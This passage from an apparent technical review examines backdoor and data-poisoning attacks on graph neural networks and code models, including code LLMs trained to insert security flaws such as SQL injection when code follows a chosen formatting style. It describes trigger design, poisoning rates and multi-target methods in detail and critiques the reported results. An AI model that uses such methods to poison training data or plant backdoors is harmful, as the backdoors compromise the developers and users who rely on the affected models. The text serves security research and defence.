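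The generator reads the features of a poisoned node and outputs features for the trigger's nodes and a number for each possible edge between them. It rounds those numbers to 0 or 1, because an edge either exists or doesn't. The attacker trains the surrogate for several steps on the poisoned graph while holding the generator fixed, then holds the surrogate fixed and adjusts the generator by one step. In principle, the generator's step should account for how the surrogate would have trained differently on the new triggers, but that takes a lot of computation, and Dai and colleagues leave it out. These two stages alternate until training ends. The attacker then attaches the finished triggers to the chosen nodes and gives those nodes the target label. Later, the same generator makes a trigger for any new node the attacker wants misclassified.

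The table shows attack success rates when the victim takes no precautions, averaged over three common types of graph network, two of which differ from the surrogate. For the fixed subgraph, the table gives the result for the better of its two versions.

| Data set | Nodes | Poisoned nodes | Fixed subgraph | Generator | Generator with similarity constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 10 | 42.5% | 90.3% | 97.0% |
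| Pubmed | 19,717 | 40 | 32.0% | 86.6% | 92.3% |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 80 | 0.0% | 88.6% | 97.4% |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 160 | 11.3% | 75.0% | 96.6% |

After edge removal, the constrained generator still succeeded more than 90% of the time on all four data sets, while no other method exceeded 28.1%. The attacker poisoned few nodes relative to the size of each graph, but only about a tenth of the nodes had labels. The 160 false labels on OGB-arxiv were therefore about 1% of the labels the model learned from, and the ten on Cora were nearly 4%.

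It is less clear how much of the success comes from a backdoor. Dai and colleagues also tested two attacks that add nodes at test time without poisoning anything. Against a model protected by edge removal, these succeeded about 77% of the time on Flickr and 66% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 99.9% and 94.1% for the constrained generator. But the upper level rewards the generator for finding whatever fools a trained graph network, and some of that might also fool a network trained on clean data. Attaching the generated triggers to inputs of an unpoisoned model would be a direct way to separate the two effects.

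The attacks also depend on false labels. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) finds that existing graph attacks have poor success rates when the attacker cannot change labels. The attacker can then attach triggers only to nodes that already belong to the target class. The model can classify those nodes correctly from their own features, so training does little to make it learn the trigger.

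### Features, frequencies and single nodes

A trigger can also leave the connections alone and change only the nodes' features, the numbers that describe them. *Krait* (2024), an attack paper that reviews earlier designs, describes one in which Xu and colleagues used an explanation method to find the nodes that mattered least to a model's prediction, then altered their features. Zheng and colleagues worked with motifs, small patterns of connection, such as triangles, that recur throughout a network. They also found that triggers worked better in unimportant parts of a graph. This may be because a trigger there competes with less evidence for the correct label.

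Spectral triggers, which *Krait* credits to Zhao and colleagues, alter node features at chosen frequencies. A feature such as account age has a low frequency if it changes little from one node to its neighbours, and a high frequency if it rises and falls sharply between them. Any set of feature values is a sum of patterns at different frequencies, just as a sound is a sum of tones. The attacker adds a signal to selected features at selected frequencies, which spreads the trigger thinly over many nodes. Attacks on images use frequencies in a similar way. Because feature triggers mostly preserve a graph's connections, defences that look for odd subgraphs are less reliable against them, according to *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026).

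In link prediction, a model estimates whether two unconnected nodes should have an edge between them, for instance to recommend a contact. The trigger can be a single node. The attacker adds a node with chosen features and connects it to both nodes in a pair, and the backdoored model then predicts an edge between them. The trigger needs no internal structure because its position between the two nodes is part of the pattern. It also resembles real evidence, since two people with a friend in common often know each other.

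### A trigger for three ways of training

All the attacks that use a surrogate assume that the victim trains in roughly the same way as the attacker. The victim's architecture can differ, and this is less of an obstacle than a different training method. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022) reports backdoors that worked in four types of graph network trained on the same poisoned data.

Liu and Li (2025), in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, took triggers optimised against a supervised model and tested them on supervised, contrastive and prompt-based models, using the Pubmed citation network. In supervised learning, the network trains directly on labelled examples. In contrastive learning, it first learns without labels, by giving similar representations to two altered copies of the same graph, and a small classifier is added afterwards. Prompt-based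 learning freezes a pretrained network and learns a small addition to the input that adapts it to a new task. Xi and colleagues' attack succeeded 88.8% of the time on a supervised model, 31.5% on a contrastive one and 21.3% on a prompt-based one. The success rate of Dai and colleagues' attack fell from 92.5% on a supervised model to 38.2% on the prompt-based one.

Liu and Li replaced the generator with a pool of subgraphs. They cut small subgraphs out of the real graph around nodes of the target class, grouped them into clusters and kept one representative from each. To poison a node, the attacker attaches the most similar subgraph in the pool. A two-level optimisation then refines the pool. The lower level trains a prompt and a classifier on top of a frozen neural network, and the upper level adjusts the subgraphs so that the classifier gives nodes carrying them the target label. The upper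 level also penalises dissimilar neighbours, much as Dai and colleagues' attack does. All the subgraphs in the pool share one target label.

Averaged over the three ways of training, the attack succeeded 92% to 96% of the time on four data sets. The best of four older attacks reached 63% to 73%. A trigger that starts as a piece of the real network taken from the target class probably resembles that class to almost any model, which would explain much of the improvement.

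Liu and Li offer a different explanation, that the triggers inherit the ability of prompts to transfer between tasks. In their proof, they argue that a well-trained graph network can produce any output, so some graph must exist that produces the wanted one. They then treat that graph as the original with a trigger attached. But the existence of such a graph doesn't show that adding a few nodes to a particular graph will produce it. Their experiments partly support the idea. On Cora, triggers optimised with two of the prompt methods succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with 83.7% for triggers optimised against a supervised model. Triggers optimised with a third prompt method succeeded only 73.8% of the time.

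The prompt-based models in these tests were also poor classifiers. Without any attack, the one in the Pubmed comparison was right 43.3% of the time on a three-class task, which is too low for deployment. Most of the networks that Liu and Li attacked had only two layers, as is normal in this field, so the results provide little evidence about larger graph models trained on many data sets at once.

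### What a change to a program must preserve

In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) list three conditions from earlier research for a trigger in a program given to a code model: the program must still compile, it must behave exactly as before, and the trigger must be rare in ordinary code, or the backdoor will go off by accident.

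They describe an attack as a pair of operations. T changes a program x into a triggered program T(x), and r changes the correct output y into the one the attacker wants. The attacker's aim is for

f(T(x)) = r(y)

to hold with high probability for the trained model f. The conditions on a valid trigger apply to T. For a defect detector, r simply replaces "defective" with "not defective".

Most triggers for code are inert statements, renamed identifiers or constructions rewritten in an equivalent form. In a function that adds up a list of prices, an attacker could insert an instruction that runs only if an impossible condition holds, give the running total an unusual name, or replace a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop. The function would still return the same sum.

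The three kinds of trigger leave different traces. An inert statement serves no purpose in the program, so a reviewer or a tool that removes unused code may catch it. A strange name can also stand out, and a defender can rename every variable by a uniform rule without harming the program. A rewrite neither adds nor removes anything, and some programmers write that way by habit.

An inert statement used as a trigger can be the same in every program, or a small grammar can generate a new one for each. Ye and colleagues' AFRAIDOOR attack instead renames identifiers to suit each program, much as a generator fits a subgraph to each graph. Lee and colleagues also test a small expression-level change that replaces a number with a sum of equal value.

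### Renaming in code search

A code-search model takes a description in ordinary English and ranks existing snippets by how well they match it. The attacker wants a chosen snippet to rank high. Sun and colleagues attacked such models in 2023 with a trigger that extends the name of a function or variable. According to Ye and colleagues, changing one name was enough to move buggy or vulnerable code into the top 11% of results.

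The danger depends on the number of candidates. Among 1,000 snippets, one in the top 11% could rank as low as 110th, and few programmers look that far. The result shows that a very small edit can influence the ranking, but an attacker would usually need a higher position to get the code used.

### Rewrites compared with insertions

Ye and colleagues' main contribution is a method for choosing rewrites. They catalogued 25 stylistic patterns in C, C++ and Java and measured how often each occurs in a large public collection of code. In one test, they varied how often the trigger pattern appeared in the clean training data. When 60% of the clean examples contained it, the average attack success rate was below 50%, because those examples paired the pattern with correct labels.

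They also measured how quickly a model learns each trigger. If L_1 is the average loss on triggered examples after one epoch and L_k is the loss after k epochs, their measure is

(L_1 − L_k) / L_1

A value near 1 means that the loss has almost vanished. Across 15 triggers, the correlation between this measure and attack success was 0.84 for clone detection (deciding whether two programs do the same thing) and 0.79 for defect detection. These correlations are less impressive than they sound because the measure uses the loss after two or three epochs, and the models in this test trained for only three, so it comes close to measuring the attack's success directly. Even so, one trigger had a value of 0.72 and never worked.

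The next table compares the kinds of trigger on CodeBERT when 1% of the training examples are poisoned.

| Task | Inert statement | Renamed identifier | Name fitted to each program | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| Defect detection | 99.8% | 99.7% | 88.4% | 70.5% |
| Translation | 90.6% | 70.7% | 97.1% | 78.3% |
| Repair | 100.0% | 98.2% | 88.2% | 97.7% |

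Rewrites generally need more poisoned examples than inert statements do, although most of the difference disappears at a 5% poisoning rate. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with natural-looking subgraphs, where less conspicuous triggers were also harder for the model to learn.

The attacker gets better concealment in return. Ye and colleagues asked two groups of ten people with computer-science backgrounds to pick out poisoned programs by majority vote. The groups found 92% and 100% of the programs with inert statements, 50% and 67% of those with renamed identifiers, and 42% and 50% of those with rewrites. The rates for inert statements and renamed identifiers are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that each was measured on about twelve poisoned programs. If so, the gap between 50% and 42% is about one program. Rewrites were clearly harder to spot than inert statements,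 but their advantage over renaming could be chance. Automated filters also flagged fewer of the rewrites.

CodeBERT dates from 2020 and has 125 million parameters. Ye and colleagues repeated the experiments on CodeT5, which has 220 million, and on a version of StarCoder with 3 billion. At a 10% poisoning rate, rewrites succeeded between 93% and 98% of the time on StarCoder. The attack did not weaken as models grew within this range, but all three are much smaller than the models programmers now use.

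### Choosing which programs to poison

Attackers usually pick the examples they poison at random. Dai and colleagues improved on this for graphs by choosing typical nodes. Lee and colleagues looked for an equivalent for code, namely programs in which only the trigger would predict the target output, so the model would have to rely on it.

Their score compares two versions of a candidate program. One contains the trigger. In the other, the trigger has been neutralised, either by covering an inserted statement with the same number of blank placeholders or by replacing an unusual name with an ordinary one. If p(y_t | x) is the probability that a partly trained scoring model gives to the target label, the score is

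| log p(y_t | triggered program) − log p(y_t | neutralised program) |

A high score means that the trigger itself is moving the model towards the target. The score does not use the original program as its reference, because removing a statement shifts everything after it, and the model may react to the shift. When Lee and colleagues used the original program, the success rate for one kind of inert statement fell from 93.5% to 83.7%, which was lower than with random selection.

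The attacker starts with a random pool of candidates, trains the scoring model for one epoch, scores every candidate, discards the worst and replaces them with new ones. The attacker gets the final set after ten such rounds. For repair models, the score uses the average log-probability of the tokens in the attacker's chosen output instead of the probability of a label.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1% (21 programs in the defect-detection data), the method had the highest success rate for all five kinds of trigger. It reached 70.7% for a fixed inert statement, compared with 60.6% for random selection, and 92.8% for a renamed function, compared with 89.2%.

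As a baseline, Lee and colleagues ran the same triggered programs through an unpoisoned model, which called between 51% and 63% of the defective ones safe. The rate is this high because CodeBERT is bad at the task, with a clean accuracy of only 63%. The 60.6% for random selection is therefore just four points above what ordinary mistakes produce, and the 70.7% is 14 points above. Ye and colleagues used the same collection of programs for defect detection, so ordinary mistakes may also account for a good deal of their 70.5% for rewrites.

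Clone detection gives a cleaner test because the unpoisoned model produced the target only about 8% of the time. With 80 of 80,000 examples poisoned and a fixed inert statement as the trigger, choosing the programs to poison at random gave an average success rate of 60%. The standard deviation was 38 points, so some attempts produced a working backdoor and others almost nothing. Choosing programs with the new score raised the average to 93.6%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. A method borrowed from image research reached nearly 100% for inert statements but failed completely when the trigger was a number rewritten as a sum, where the new score reached between 80% and 87%.

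Another borrowed method counts how often a model learns an example and then forgets it. This worked on image classifiers trained for 60 epochs, but a code model with general pre-training needs only three to five epochs. In the renaming experiments, the code model never forgot 96.4% of the candidates, so the count could hardly rank them.

The main experiments assume that the attacker has the victim's training data and uses the same kind of model as the victim. Using different models, with CodeT5 to choose programs and CodeBERT as the victim, weakened the attack by at most three percentage points. However, Lee and colleagues tested only these two small models and no defences.

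### Large code models

*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) notes that outsiders usually can't access a large hosted model's training data or process, so researchers have turned to attacking the model's instructions. These attacks don't change the weights, so they are not backdoors in the sense used here. Researchers still study backdoors in models that anyone can download and retrain. *AKRASIA* (2026), for example, attacks code models that reason before answering.

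Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, used code formatting as the trigger in models with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues had ruled out triggers made of spacing and line breaks because many programmers use automatic formatters, which would erase them. *Poison with Style* instead uses the style that a formatter produces as the trigger, so the victim's own formatter inserts it and the attacker never has to edit the victim's code.

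The attacker fine-tunes and publishes a model rather than poisoning someone else's training data. The model first learns to notice formatting by completing real Python scripts in five common styles. It then trains on equal parts poisoned and benign examples, which teach it to insert a security flaw when code is in the trigger style and to complete other code safely. Combining the two stages failed, apparently because the ordinary scripts outnumbered the poisoned examples.

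The main tests used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The success rate depended on the flaw and on the code the model was completing. For missing input checks, the model wrote vulnerable code in 94.9% of triggered cases on artificial test programs, 90.9% on real scripts chosen to suit the flaw, and 46.8% on real scripts picked at random. For SQL injection, a flaw that lets outsiders send commands to a database, the figures were 67.2%, 35.3% and 1.0%. SQL injection requires code that uses a database, which most scripts don't have. Without the trigger style, the model trained on missing input checks left them out in at most 5.8% of cases.

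The backdoor noticeably reduced performance on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The original model solved 85.4% of them, and the backdoored versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. The abstract gives the loss for the missing-checks model as less than 5%, but the paper's results show drops of 5.4 and 6.9 points on its two benchmarks. A common style is also a strange choice of trigger, because the backdoor would activate for everyone who uses that formatter, giving the attacker more victims but also making discovery more likely.

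These results show that backdoors still work in code models at least ten times the size of the StarCoder version that Ye and colleagues tested. Half the examples in the final stage of training contained the attacker's flaw, so the results don't show that an outsider could plant a backdoor with a few poisoned files. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

### Continuous and discrete edits

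An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, see how the model's output changes, and adjust again. The steps are so small that the attacker can treat brightness as continuous and use calculus to find the best direction for each adjustment. Such fine adjustments also let the attacker fade a trigger until people can't see it, or blend it over a whole picture.

An edge in a graph is either present or absent, so a trigger generator cannot directly learn which edges to include by gradient descent. Dai and colleagues' generator rounds each possible edge to 0 or 1 when it builds the trigger, but computes gradients during training as if the edge had kept its fractional value. Node features are often decimal numbers, which an attacker can adjust almost as freely as pixels. Graph triggers are therefore partly continuous, which is one reason feature and spectral triggers are possible.

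Attackers have less freedom with programs because many code edits are all-or-nothing. A variable is either renamed or not, and there is no intermediate step between two forms of a loop. Attackers on code mostly work from a list of permitted edits and test which ones the model learns. One-to-N attacks on images select a target by varying the strength of a single pattern, which has no direct equivalent in a renamed variable.

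Discrete edits also have an advantage for the attacker. Lee and colleagues could measure a trigger's influence because they knew exactly which tokens belonged to it. And renaming a variable or rewriting a loop can leave what the program does unchanged, whereas even a faint image trigger changes the picture.

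## Several triggers in one graph neural network

*Multi-target & Multi-trigger Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, a conference poster by Xu and Picek (2023), applies two attack schemes from image classifiers to graphs. In a one-to-N attack, different values of a single trigger select different targets. Many node features are numbers, so they can serve as this kind of trigger. In an N-to-one attack, the backdoor activates only when all N triggers are present. The best attack success rate on node classification was 99.72%.

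*Krait* describes an attack that picks nodes at random, sets some of their features to specific values and changes their labels. In a payment network, one value in an account's turnover field might make the model label the account honest, and another might make it label the account dormant. The attack used only two or four triggers, which *Krait*, itself an attack paper, criticises as too few to cover every label.

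The poster's results were preliminary, and 99.72% is a maximum, not an average. An N-to-one attack must also rarely succeed when only some of the triggers are present. In the image version with three triggers, any one alone still produced the target about 25% of the time. *Connecting the dots*, Xu's (2024) doctoral dissertation, lists the poster among its publications but still describes both schemes as future work for graph networks trained in one place.

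Yang and colleagues list another attack, MLGB (2024), as N-to-N, meaning that it has several triggers and several targets.

### Triggers split among participants

Xu's dissertation does contain a detailed study of several triggers with one shared target, in federated learning. In each round, n participants train the shared model on their own graphs, and a server averages the weights they send back:

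w_new = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n) / n

The attack targets models that classify whole graphs. In the distributed version, each of M malicious participants plants a different subgraph. In the centralised version, a single malicious participant puts all M subgraphs into every graph it poisons. The triggers are random subgraphs, inserted by rewiring the connections among existing nodes, as in the attack by Zhang and colleagues. Each subgraph has 20% as many nodes as the average graph, and each malicious participant poisons 20% of its own graphs.

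The centralised version did not behave like an N-to-one attack, although it resembles one in that the poisoned graphs always contain the full set of triggers. With five participants and two subgraphs, either subgraph alone succeeded about as often as both together. Xu found the same in the malicious participant's own model before the server did any averaging, so averaging was not the cause. With three subgraphs, the full set succeeded somewhat more often than its parts on the original data sets.

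Earlier research on images had found the opposite, with the parts much weaker than the whole. Xu attributes this to the parts of the image trigger being less than three pixels apart, so a model could learn them as one pattern. In a graph, the parts land on random nodes and have no fixed arrangement to learn. If this explanation is right, an N-to-one attack that uses subgraphs would probably need training examples that pair incomplete sets of parts with the correct label.

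The distributed attack usually did at least as well as the centralised one. On NCI1, a set of 4,110 chemical compounds, its success rate on a graph attention network was 17.54 percentage points higher with two malicious participants out of five, and 20.65 points higher with three. But the distributed attack also had more poisoned graphs and more malicious models in the average, so its advantage may have little to do with splitting the trigger. Xu also tried a fairer comparison, giving every malicious participant the same subgraph, and found that this was no stronger than giving them different ones.

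Xu then increased the number of participants from 5 to 20, keeping 40% of them malicious in the distributed attack. These tests used TRIANGLES, an artificial data set of 45,000 graphs in ten classes. The distributed attack stayed about as effective, while the centralised one became much weaker. Averaging partly explains the difference, since a lone attacker's weights make up a fifth of the average with five participants and a twentieth with 20.

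Lack of space may also have contributed. With 20 participants, the eight subgraphs had about four nodes each, or about 32 in total, but the average TRIANGLES graph has only 21. The centralised attacker could not have fitted all eight into most graphs without some overwriting parts of others.

With 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, the distributed attack succeeded 20.49% of the time on GraphSAGE, a common type of graph network. Xu considers this still effective, but the attack succeeded only 8.01% and 1.95% of the time on the other two types tested, so it mostly failed in larger federations at these settings. Increasing each trigger from 15% to 30% of the average graph, or from about three nodes to six, raised the distributed attack's success rate from 9% to 80% in the five-participant experiment on TRIANGLES with two attackers.

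In *Unveiling the Threat*, a journal article on the same attacks, Xu, Koffas and Picek (2024) found that neither of two defences could eliminate the attacks without affecting the model's main task.

### A separate target for every class

Triggers that share a target can reinforce one another, so separate targets are a harder test. In *Attack by Yourself*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to let an attacker target any class in a node-classification data set. (This is a different team from the one that planted ten triggers in image classifiers.) They first extended Dai and colleagues' attack, which trains a generator to make triggers that resemble their surroundings, by using one generator for each target. They tested this on Flickr, a network of images in seven classes. The first two rows below come from the 2024 version of the paper.

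| Number of targets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 99.7% | 98.1% | 65.5% | 49.2% | 34.6% | 29.9% | 24.7% |
| Targets reached per node | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The last row multiplies the success rate by the number of targets, which gives the average number of different targets an attacker could reach from the same node. On Flickr, this number never rose above two, however many generators the attacker trained.

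Li, Liu and colleagues blame the generators, which are small networks with no built-in knowledge of which subgraphs push a node towards which class, but their other results don't fit this explanation well. Xi and colleagues' older generator, which has no similarity constraint, succeeded 93.1% of the time on Flickr with all seven targets. The constraint is a more likely cause, since seven triggers that all have to resemble the same node can't differ much from one another. Flickr may also be unusual. On OGB-arxiv, a citation network with 40 subject areas, the constrained generator had an average success rate of 63.7%, so it could make the model assign a typical paper to about 25 of them.

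### Triggers taken from the attacked graph

The new attack replaces the generators with a pool of subgraphs for each class. The attacker starts by choosing random nodes and collecting their near neighbours, which gives several hundred small subgraphs, and trains an ordinary graph network on the clean data. The next step is to attach each subgraph t to a set of representative nodes and measure how the network's predictions change:

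shift(t) = average over the representative nodes i of [f(G_i + t) − f(G_i)]

Here f gives a probability for each class, and G_i is again the part of the graph that affects node i. The shift has one number per class. If attaching a subgraph raises the average probability of class A from 0.10 to 0.45 and raises no other class's probability as much, the subgraph's largest shift is 0.35 and it becomes a candidate trigger for A. The attacker discards any subgraph whose largest shift is 0.2 or less and keeps the 40 strongest for each class.

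To attack a node, the attacker chooses a target and then follows what the paper calls "select then attach". From the target's pool, the attacker selects the subgraph whose features are most similar to the node's. The attacker then connects the node to the most similar trigger node and to any others above a similarity threshold. More edges make the trigger stronger, but edges between dissimilar nodes make the trigger easier to find.

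A two-level optimisation then refines the pool, much as in Dai and colleagues' attack. Each step draws one random target per node instead of trying them all, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of targets. On OGB-arxiv, training took 117 seconds, compared with 99 for the constrained generators.

Liu and Li also used a pool of subgraphs, but all of them had the same target. On the small citation network Cora, their success rate barely changed when they increased the pool from 20 triggers to 100. When each class had a separate target, the success rate on Flickr peaked at 40 triggers per class and then fell. Li, Liu and colleagues think larger pools include triggers that the optimisation has not refined enough.

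### Results with up to 40 targets

The table shows average success rates without defences. Every class is a target, and the last column gives the best result among four older attacks.

| Data set | Targets | Poisoned nodes | Poisoned nodes per target | Subgraph pool | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | 3 | 150 | 50 | 96.4% | 91.5% |
| Bitcoin | 3 | 300 | 100 | 90.6% | 80.1% |
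| Facebook | 4 | 100 | 25 | 91.7% | 86.6% |
| Cora | 7 | 100 | 14 | 97.4% | 87.7% |
| Flickr | 7 | 300 | 43 | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 800 | 20 | 83.8% | 68.8% |

One of the older attacks used a fixed subgraph and scored 33.3% on Pubmed, 14.3% on Cora and 2.5% on OGB-arxiv. Each score is one divided by the number of classes, so even 33.3% on Pubmed means the attack failed completely. When every class is a target, a trigger that does nothing gets exactly this score, because the model's unchanged answer always matches one of the targets.

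The result on OGB-arxiv is the most impressive relative to that floor. An average of 83.8% over 40 targets means that an attacker could move a typical paper into about 33 of the 40 subject areas. Success ranged from 74.8% on GraphSAGE to 98.6% on a graph attention network. Li, Liu and colleagues expect success to fall as targets are added, but we can't tell from these figures how steeply, because the data sets also differ in size and in the number of poisoned nodes per target.

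The Bitcoin figures are less informative because clean accuracy was 78.3% for every attack and for a clean model, which suggests that the models gave nearly all ordinary transactions the same label. The 100 poisoned nodes on Cora were ten times as many as Dai and colleagues had used. Only a fifth of the nodes in training had labels, so there was roughly one false label for every four or five correct ones.

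As with Dai and colleagues' generator, it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from a backdoor. Every subgraph in the pool initially raised the target's probability by an average of more than 20 percentage points in an unpoisoned model. In one test on Flickr, Li, Liu and colleagues assigned the subgraphs to targets at random, regardless of which target each one favoured. Success fell from 89.4% to 67.4%, so the subgraphs' initial effect helps, but the attack often succeeds without it. However, the finished triggers were also optimised against a surrogate model, so this doesn't replace a test on an unpoisoned model.

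The features of the borrowed subgraphs mattered more than their connections. Starting from random connections reduced the attack's success rate to 82.0%, and starting from random features reduced it to 61.5%, with very uneven results across runs and network types. Borrowing from the real graph was also meant to make the triggers hard to notice. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), a defence paper, found that trigger nodes remain abnormal however many targets the attacker uses.

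### Attaching triggers to whole graphs

Earlier backdoor attacks on whole-graph classification usually replaced part of the graph with a trigger. Khan, Miah and Bi (2026), in *BadImplant*, argue that this fails with several targets because it damages the original graphs and the triggers interfere with one another. Their attack adds the trigger as new nodes without changing the existing graph. The attacker can poison training data but knows nothing about the victim's model.

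For each target class, the attacker generates one random subgraph with a chosen size and density. If the data set has node features, the trigger's nodes get random values within the normal range. Otherwise, the model uses each node's number of connections as its feature. The attacker then takes a fixed share of the graphs from every other class, connects the trigger to a random node in each with a single edge, and gives these graphs the target label. The attacker combines the poisoned graphs for all targets with the clean ones, and the victim trains on the result.

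The main experiments had three targets. On CIFAR-10 images converted into graphs, with each node representing an image patch, all three triggers succeeded more than 99.8% of the time. Across four types of graph network, the success rate stayed above 99.7% and clean accuracy fell by 0.75 to 2.79 percentage points. Joining the trigger with up to five edges instead of one made no real difference.

Khan and colleagues then increased the number of targets to ten, which is every class in the data set.

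| Targets | Poisoned graphs | Average success rate | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,075 | 99.93% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 99.89% | 1.20 |
| 5 | 10,125 | 99.92% | 1.18 |
| 8 | 16,200 | 99.89% | 2.46 |
| 10 | 20,250 | 99.87% | 3.13 |

The amount of poisoned data grew with the number of targets, because the stated poisoning rate of 5% applies separately to each trigger and each class other than its target. With 45,000 training graphs in ten equal classes, that is 2,025 poisoned graphs per trigger. The total for ten triggers equals 45% of the original training set.

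The quantity of poisoned data accounts for nearly all of the extra loss of clean accuracy. In a separate test with only three triggers, Khan and colleagues raised the poisoning rate. Clean accuracy fell by 2.66 points with about 18,200 poisoned graphs and by 4.53 points with 24,300. With ten triggers and 20,250 poisoned graphs, it fell by 3.13 points, about what one would expect from the quantity of poisoned data alone, so the number of triggers seems to have done little additional harm.

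An attacker may not need that much poisoned data. With three triggers, a poisoning rate of 1%, or 405 poisoned graphs per trigger, still gave success rates above 99.7%. ENZYMES, a collection of 600 protein graphs in six classes, is a harder test because each trigger had only about 20 poisoned graphs. Success rates there were between 89% and 94%.

### Shape and features in the trigger

The triggers in *BadImplant* are subgraphs, but on CIFAR-10 the model must have distinguished them by their random feature values rather than their shape. In one test, Khan and colleagues set the density to 100%, so that every node in a trigger was connected to every other. All three triggers had the same number of nodes, so their connections were identical, yet each trigger produced its own target 99.92% of the time.

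The tests of trigger size also fit this. Triggers of two or three nodes, 2% of the average graph's node count, succeeded at least 99% of the time. There are very few ways to connect two or three nodes but a huge number of possible feature values, which probably explains why ten triggers could coexist so easily. The experiment shows that a graph network can learn ten distinct sets of feature values, which is a weaker result than learning ten different shapes.

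Two collections of Reddit discussions test shape more directly, because their nodes have no features. Three triggers succeeded between 96.38% and 99.64% of the time on these, but the attacker had to match density to size, with larger triggers needing sparser connections. Triggers with 20% as many nodes as the average graph worked best at densities of 2% to 10%, and those with 5% as many worked best at 10% to 20%. Khan and colleagues found the right density by trying different values, which might be harder for an attacker who can see only a small part of the data. They tested more than three targets only on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how many triggers a model could distinguish by shape alone.

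The position of the trigger mattered less. On the larger Reddit collection, joining triggers to nodes chosen by their connections or similarity gave success rates of at least 97.75% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.46 to 2.96 points. The paper recommends random positions and reports a success rate above 99.89% and a loss of 0.75 points for them, but those figures come from its main CIFAR-10 experiment. In its main results for this Reddit collection, random positions gave a slightly lower success rate than on CIFAR-10 and a loss of 0.50 points, so they still reduced clean accuracy less than the chosen positions did.

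### Replacement compared with attachment

Khan and colleagues support their argument for attachment by running a replacement attack on the same five data sets with three targets each.

| Data set | Clean model's accuracy | Success, replacement | Clean accuracy, replacement | Success, attachment | Clean accuracy, attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.6% | 2.5%, 21.9%, 78.1% | 18.1% | 99.8%, 99.9%, 99.9% | 90.5% |
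| CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 99.3%, 99.0%, 99.5% | 51.7% | 99.9% or more for each | 51.8% |
| ENZYMES | 59.2% | 19.8%, 14.0%, 75.5% | 25.0% | 93.1%, 89.0%, 94.1% | 55.8% |
| Reddit, 11 classes | 49.6% | 58.5%, 87.0%, 57.1% | 48.7% | 99.6%, 98.8%, 98.7% | 49.1% |
| Reddit, 5 classes | 56.6% | 64.0%, 82.3%, 37.4% | 56.5% | 98.9%, 99.3%, 96.4% | 56.3% |

Attachment did better than replacement in every row, but by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10. Replacement can therefore support three separate targets, at least on some data.

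The collapse on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits converted into graphs, is the most striking result and the hardest to believe. The three success rates add up to 102.5%, close to the 100% one would expect if the model gave most graphs the third target regardless of which trigger they contained. Clean accuracy fell to 18.1%, so the model also misclassified most graphs without a trigger. Yet the number of graphs the attacker altered was only about 13.5% of the size of the training set. Altering that many graphs shouldn't destroy a model's accuracy on all the others, and on CIFAR-10 the same procedure lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

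Interference between triggers doesn't explain this well either, because it would mainly affect graphs that contained a trigger. A failed training run is at least as plausible. Khan and colleagues ran the replacement attack themselves, with the same settings as their own attack, and report one figure for each trigger without saying how much it varied between runs. The ENZYMES result has the same pattern, with success rates adding up to 109% and a large loss of clean accuracy. It is based on only about 100 test graphs per trigger.

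The Reddit results are better evidence for attachment. Replacement barely changed clean accuracy on Reddit, so training had clearly worked, but the success rates for the three targets add up to 203% and 184%. An attacker could reach about two of the three targets from a typical graph, which looks like real confusion between triggers.

A plausible reason is that an attached trigger is the same in every graph, except for the one node that joins it to the rest. When an attacker rewires existing nodes instead, as Zhang and colleagues did, those nodes keep their edges to the rest of the graph, so their numbers of connections vary from one graph to the next. On Reddit, these numbers are the only features the model has. Even so, a fair comparison would choose the best size and density for each method separately.

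Attachment is also more practical for some attackers. Someone who wants to disguise a fraudulent account can create new accounts and link them to it, but usually can't change the connections among other people's accounts. The attacker still has to add many nodes, though. The standard trigger had 10% as many nodes as the average graph in the Reddit collections and 20% as many in the others, or about 39 or 51 extra participants in a Reddit discussion and about 24 extra nodes in a CIFAR-10 graph. For CIFAR-10, the attacker would also have to tamper with the graph after it was converted from a picture, because changing the picture wouldn't add a separate cluster of nodes joined by one edge.

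## Several triggers in one code model

People who build a code model usually start with one that someone else has pre-trained on millions of programs, and fine-tune it on a smaller data set for their own task, such as finding defects or translating Java into C#. An attacker who publishes the pre-trained model can reach everyone who builds on it, but has to plant the backdoor before anyone has chosen a task, so there are no labels yet to use as targets. The backdoor also has to survive fine-tuning on clean data that the attacker never sees.

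Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, solved the problem of the missing labels for ordinary language models. Such a model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and the victim adds a small classifier that assigns a label based on the vector. Shen and colleagues trained the model to produce one fixed vector for every text that contained the trigger, so the victim's classifier gives all those texts the same label.

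The attacker can't predict which label that will be, because it depends on the victim's data and on chance during fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues therefore planted several triggers, each with its own vector, hoping that different vectors would lead to different labels. The attacker can test the finished system to find out which label each trigger produces.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, adapted this idea to source code and extended it to models that write programs. (They are not the researchers named Li who planted several triggers in image classifiers and graph networks.)

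### A fixed vector for each trigger

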